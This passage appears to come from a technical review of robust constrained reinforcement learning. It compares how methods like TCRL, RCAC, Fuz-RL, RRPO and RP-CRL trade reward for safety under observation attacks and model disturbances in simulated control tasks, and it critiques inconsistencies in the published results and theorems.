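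Because the worst-case performance is hard to compute, Andam and colleagues bound its distance from ordinary performance by

$$\frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

times the average change in the action probabilities (in total variation) that an attack can cause. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $R=1$, the factor is 200, so an average change of 0.1 already allows a drop of 20, the full range of returns. The bound can steer training towards policies that react less to corrupted observations, but a designer who needs a guaranteed floor would have to evaluate the worst case directly.

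## What the experiments found

Theoretical bounds on performance loss are mostly too loose to predict a robust agent's actual loss, so it has to be measured. In the most detailed comparison, robust training reduced reward in the undisturbed environment by 7% to 17% and reduced safety costs under attack by 70% to more than 99%. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 also report fewer violations, but most of them test against random noise or a single altered setting, which is weak evidence about the worst case.

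### What robustness cost and what it prevented

Xu and colleagues trained two simulated robots, a ball and a car, either to circle a hazard or to run between two boundaries. They averaged each result over 50 episodes and 10 random seeds, first without disturbance and then under four attacks on the agent's observations:

- random noise;
- the observation that changes the agent's action most;
- the observation with the highest expected safety cost;
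- a "temporally coupled" attack, which links each error to the previous one and tries to lower the reward as well as raise the safety cost.

The first four rows of the table compare TCRL with an ordinary PPO-Lagrangian agent, which adjusts a multiplier but is not trained for robustness. Each safety cost is for whichever of the four attacks harmed that agent most. The other rows come from the studies described below. A dash means the study's tables have no separate score for the undisturbed environment.

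| Test | Reward given up without disturbance | Violations under disturbance, ordinary agent | Violations under disturbance, robust agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball circling, TCRL | 17% | cost 76.4 | cost 15.6 |
| Ball running, TCRL | 9% | cost 241.5 | cost 6.6 |
| Car circling, TCRL | 8% | cost 25.6 | cost 7.6 |
| Car running, TCRL | 7% | cost 282.0 | cost 0.7 |
| Pole balancing with noisy movement, RCAC | – | cost 294.6 | cost 177.8 |
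| Pole balancing with an altered pole, Fuz-RL | – | 27% | 22% |
| Quadrotor tracking with altered mass, Fuz-RL | – | 58% | 38% |
| Power grid with altered generators, Fuz-RL | – | 52% | 47% |

RCAC is the neural-network version of RNPG, the single-maximum method. Ganguly and colleagues tested it on CartPole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. They added a random amount between 0 and 0.04 to each next state and set the safety limit at 200. The ordinary agent earned a reward of 495.2 but exceeded the limit by almost half. RCAC earned 494.8 and stayed within the limit, so robustness barely reduced reward under this noise. A variant with natural-gradient steps also stayed within the limit, though narrowly, at 198.0. A robust version of the switching method CRPO slightly exceeded it, at 213.5, and earned a little less reward.

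The epigraph method also stayed within the cost limit, with a cost of 53.8, although Ganguly and colleagues describe their own methods as the only ones that did. Its reward was only 114.8, apparently because its episodes ended early, and it took four times as long to train as RCAC.

Wan and colleagues added Fuz-RL, their method of weighting disturbances, to three existing safe learning algorithms. They tested each algorithm with and without Fuz-RL on balancing and tracking tasks for a pole on a cart and for a quadrotor. The disturbances were noise in the observations, a temporary push on the actions, and random changes to physical properties such as the length of the pole. Each test used 10 seeds, with 10 episodes per seed. In 36 comparisons, Fuz-RL lowered the rate of violations in 29, left it unchanged in 5 and raised it in 2. It raised the reward in 31 and lowered it in 5.

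Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For example, in the pole-balancing task with noisy observations, Fuz-RL reduced PPO-Lagrangian's violation rate from 40% to 34%, but the standard deviations were 14 and 11 percentage points.

Changing the underlying algorithm sometimes improved safety more than adding the robust method, Fuz-RL. In quadrotor tracking, the CUP algorithm without Fuz-RL had violation rates of 4%, 37% and 12% under the three disturbances, while PPO-Lagrangian with Fuz-RL had rates of 28%, 64% and 38%.

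Fuz-RL was also not clearly safer than Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty, the earlier method that gives harmful models more weight. It earned more reward in 30 of 36 comparisons but had fewer violations in only 19.

A relative improvement can also leave an agent far from safe. Wan and colleagues trained with a cost limit of 1 over 150 steps for the pole and 10 over 250 steps for the quadrotor. If each violating step adds 1 to the cost and the reported rate is the share of steps that violate a constraint, these limits correspond to rates of 0.7% and 4%. The only entries in their main table that would then meet the limit are CUP with and without Fuz-RL, both at 4% in quadrotor tracking with noisy observations.

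The results on the power-grid test were similar. The agent had to keep the frequency of a simulated 10-generator grid within 0.2 Hz of its target. Fuz-RL reduced the violation rate from 17% to 14% under noisy measurements and from 16% to 13% under delayed and biased controls. When the generators' physical properties drifted by up to 10%, Fuz-RL still violated the limits 47% of the time.

### The price of never leaving the robust region

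One experiment by Wan and colleagues compares Fuz-RL with a min-max method. An object moves along a line, and its position and velocity must both stay between −2 and 2. The robust invariant set covers only 23.6% of the permitted states, and the min-max agent never leaves it. Fuz-RL, which is allowed to leave the set, earned 2.17 times as much reward as the min-max agent and had a safety rate of 97%. A method with no robustness crossed the boundary in 32.6% of cases.

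A cautious agent gives up an unusually large amount of reward in this test because the two highest reward peaks lie just outside the permitted region, where position and speed are both 2.2 or both −2.2. The agent therefore gets more reward by approaching the boundary. The min-max agent would give up less in a task whose rewards lie in the middle of the region.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a violation. A 3% failure rate may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that only has to be restarted after braking too late, but not for a drone above a crowd. Wan and colleagues call the min-max method overly conservative, but it is the only one of the three meant to keep the object safe against every allowed disturbance.

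### Small problems where the worst case can be calculated

If a problem has only a few states, a program can calculate the worst kernel instead of sampling disturbances. Ganguly and colleagues did this for RNPG in four such problems: a swimmer in a river with six islands, a randomly generated problem with 15 states and 20 actions, a frozen lake with moving hazards, and a garbage-collecting robot. They compared RNPG with the epigraph method and with RPPG, a version of RNPG that uses a different rule to limit each policy step.

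| Problem | Safety limit | RNPG: reward, safety | RPPG: reward, safety | Epigraph method: reward, safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| River | at most 42.5 | 102.1, 42.2 | 120.3, 43.1 | 121.2, 48.1 |
| Random problem | at least 90 | 208.1, 98.7 | 102.6, 96.5 | 100.6, 108.3 |
| Frozen lake | at most 52.5 | 109.2, 39.2 | 61.4, 53.1 | 60.3, 57.7 |
| Garbage collection | at most 52.5 | 172.2, 22.1 | 161.2, 49.2 | 142.5, 55.6 |

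RNPG stayed within the limit in all four problems and got the highest reward in three. In the fourth, the river problem, it got less reward than the other two methods, but both of them exceeded the limit. RNPG was also two to six times as fast as the epigraph method, depending on the problem and the discount factor.

Some of these conclusions depend on limits that the paper reports inconsistently. Its list of settings gives the river's limit as 42, which RNPG's 42.2 would exceed. The same list gives limits of 55 for the lake and 60 for garbage collection. With a limit of 60, the epigraph method would no longer fail the garbage-collection task.

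The reward scale is also unclear. In the river, lake and garbage problems, the agent receives a reward of at most 1 per step, so with the stated discount factor of 0.99, its total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. Most of the reported rewards in those problems are higher. The evaluation must have used some other scale, so the scores are useful only for comparing methods on the same problem.

The comparison may also put the epigraph method at a disadvantage. Each method had 1,000 policy updates, but the epigraph method had to divide them among 10 budgets, which left 100 for each. Its violations may therefore come from stopping each search too early. All three methods are robust, so the tests rank them against each other but don't measure how much performance is lost by making a policy robust.

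### Disturbances outside the training set

The experiments in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* show that a test's disturbance can easily fall outside the uncertainty set.

The first experiment uses a grid of 4 by 6 cells. The agent earns 1 for reaching the target, loses 1 for hitting an obstacle, and loses 0.1 for any other move. The safety cost counts obstacles hit and attempts to leave the grid, and its limit is 0.2. A short route passes close to the obstacles, and a longer one avoids them. Every move succeeds during training, but in the test the agent has a 20% chance of slipping on each move. Over three seeds, RRPO learned the longer route, and the non-robust method CRPO learned the shorter one. When the agent never slips, the longer route lowers RRPO's reward by 0.1 for each extra step.

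RRPO's uncertainty set limits the change in the next-state probabilities, measured in the 2-norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). A 20% slip moves 0.2 of the probability from the intended cell to other cells, so the set includes this slip only if its radius is above 0.2. The published settings don't include a radius for this task.

The second task is mountain car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The safety cost is the number of steps the car spends at a speed above 0.06, with a limit of 4. RRPO and CRPO both stayed within the limit under normal gravity. In the test with 20% stronger gravity, RRPO's safety cost was much lower than CRPO's.

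The radius was 0.0002, which the researchers picked by hand from five values. The normal car always moves to one definite next state, so within this set the adversary can divert at most 0.02% of the probability at each step. Stronger gravity changes the next state every time, which puts the test disturbance far outside the set, so the theorem doesn't cover RRPO's success. The robust term may have worked as a general safety margin, which is useful but much harder to rely on in a new environment.

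Even inside this tiny set, the theorem's guarantee is weak. Its full version requires a tolerance above $4\ell c/(1-\gamma)^2$. With a diameter of $c=0.0002$, $\gamma=0.99$ and again $\ell=1$, this threshold is 8, twice the safety limit.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested their peak-cost method, RP-CRL, by drawing gravity from a normal distribution with a different spread in training and testing. The standard deviation rose from 0.5 in training to 2.0 in the test for CartPole, and fell from 2.0 to 1.5 for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A normal distribution has no largest value, so neither test has a worst case that an agent could be safe against.

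In the CartPole test, RP-CRL had a peak cost of zero, while a primal-dual agent exceeded the cost limit. An agent trained with the same surrogate objective as RP-CRL, but only under normal gravity, also stayed within the limit. This suggests that the objective accounts for much of the advantage over the primal-dual agent, and that robust training added a margin below the limit.

The peak-cost limit of 2 in that test was also loose. The cart is supposed to stay within 1 of the centre, and beyond that the cost equals its distance from the centre. The limit therefore lets the cart travel twice as far as it should. RP-CRL's peak cost was zero, so it also met the stricter requirement of staying within 1.

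On HalfCheetah, RP-CRL kept its peak cost below the limit of 0.1 and earned the highest return of the four methods in the disturbed test. Its return during training was lower than that of two of the others, which trained under normal gravity. Because RP-CRL was the only method trained with varied gravity, the experiment can't separate the effect of its worst-case term from that of training in more environments. A primal-dual agent trained with the same variation would have been a more informative baseline.

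HalfCheetah's safety cost depends only on the force the agent applies at each joint. An agent that never applies a force above 0.6 meets the limit under any gravity, so the test shows robustness of reward more than robustness of safety. The same is true of RRPO's HalfCheetah experiment, which limits the energy in the agent's actions. In that experiment, a robust method with no safety limit earned the most reward but exceeded the energy limit. RRPO stayed within the limit and earned more reward than a robust primal-dual method.

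### Searching for the worst disturbance

Testing with random noise can miss a dangerous disturbance even if that disturbance is inside the uncertainty set. In the CartPole test of RCAC, the noise was uniform between 0 and 0.04, averaging 0.02. A constant error of 0.04 would be within the same range but twice that average. The variant that averaged 198.0 against a limit of 200 would exceed the limit if this error raised its average by more than 2.

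In 2022, Liu and colleagues studied attackers that search for harmful observations. They found that attacks designed to lower an agent's reward, the usual kind in reinforcement learning, don't always make a safe agent exceed its safety limit. Their attackers maximise the safety cost or the reward instead, and training against them made agents better at staying within their limits.

Xu and colleagues' results confirm that reward can be a misleading measure of safety. When they attacked the ordinary agent with observations chosen for the highest expected safety cost, its reward rose by 7% to 13% in all four tasks, while its safety cost in car running rose from 0 to 282.

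Their comparison with an agent trained against that same attack shows why a single attack isn't enough. The table gives the safety cost of both robust agents under two of the attacks:

| Task | Highest-cost attack: agent trained against it | Highest-cost attack: TCRL | Temporally coupled attack: agent trained against the other attack | Temporally coupled attack: TCRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
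| Ball circling | 8.6 | 15.6 | 25.3 | 3.8 |
| Ball running | 4.6 | 6.6 | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| Car circling | 2.7 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Car running | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Each agent did better against the attack it was designed for. Under the most harmful of the four attacks, TCRL was safer in the two ball tasks and the other agent was safer in the two car tasks. Without disturbance, TCRL gave up less reward than the other agent in three tasks and about the same amount in car running.

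In every task, the simpler highest-cost attack did three to four times as much harm to TCRL as the temporally coupled attack, which Xu and colleagues call the worst case.

The temporally coupled attack also failed at its own objective, which is to minimise the reward minus a fraction of the safety cost. In all four tasks, TCRL earned more reward under this attack than without it, and the reward rose by far more than the safety cost. In car running, the reward rose from 760 to 900, while the safety cost rose only from 0 to 0.18. The attacker could have achieved a lower value of this objective by leaving the observations unchanged. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher reward to TCRL's defences, but a better attacker would not have raised it.

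The paper claims reductions in safety cost of up to 19,078%, but a cost that can't be negative can't fall by more than 100%. The figure comes from car running, where the cost was 34.52 for an agent trained with random noise and 0.18 for TCRL, a reduction of 99.5%. The agent trained against the highest-cost attack had a cost of 0.36, so TCRL's cost was 50% lower.

An ablation study tested TCRL with one part removed at a time. Removing the worst-case cost estimate raised the safety cost under the temporally coupled attack from 3.8 to 17.5 in ball circling and from 0.2 to 20.5 in car running. Removing the two constraints on the pattern of rewards cut the safety cost to zero in both tasks, but it also lowered the agent's reward by 17% in each. The worst-case estimate therefore provides most of the safety, and the reward constraints mainly improve performance.

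### What survives of the theory

Few of the tested systems meet the assumptions of the theorems published with them. RNPG's theorem, for example, assumes that no transition becomes more than about 1% likelier. In the river problem, the adversary multiplies the probability of each next state by $e^{V/0.1}$, where $V$ is that state's future cost, and then rescales. Suppose a swimmer has a 30% chance of reaching the next island, where the future cost is 1 higher than in the other possible states. The adversary raises that chance to more than 99.9%. RNPG did well anyway, so the assumption may be stricter than necessary, but the theorem can't explain the result.

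RCAC and RP-CRL both rely on a formula in which the worst disturbance adds a penalty proportional to the size of the value function's weights. The formula is exact when the value function is linear in a fixed set of features. With a neural network, the penalty is only an analogy and no longer corresponds to a known set of kernels. Both papers leave convergence guarantees for their neural network versions to future work.

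RP-CRL's guarantee also depends on the constant $\beta$ that scales down the reward. An exact solution of its surrogate problem can exceed the peak-cost limit by at most $1/(\beta(1-\gamma))$. Assuming $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is 4 for CartPole ($\beta=25$), which is twice the limit, and about 0.003 for HalfCheetah ($\beta=30{,}000$), a small fraction of the limit of 0.1.

TCRL's theorem assumes a deterministic policy and an exact calculation of the worst action that a corrupted observation could trigger. In practice, a network estimates the worst-case cost using an approximate set of possible actions. The printed training formula takes the minimum future cost over those actions, but the definition takes the maximum. This is probably a misprint, since a network trained on the minimum would estimate the best case.

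The theorems don't cover these networks, so a designer has to judge them by their tests. Tests are most convincing when the correct answer is known, as in 2023, when Li and colleagues compared a learned safe region with the exact one for an object on a line. For larger systems, the nearest substitute is to run several attackers that search for failures in different ways and to report the most harmful result. Of the 2025 and 2026 studies here, only the one by Xu and colleagues provides the data to do this.
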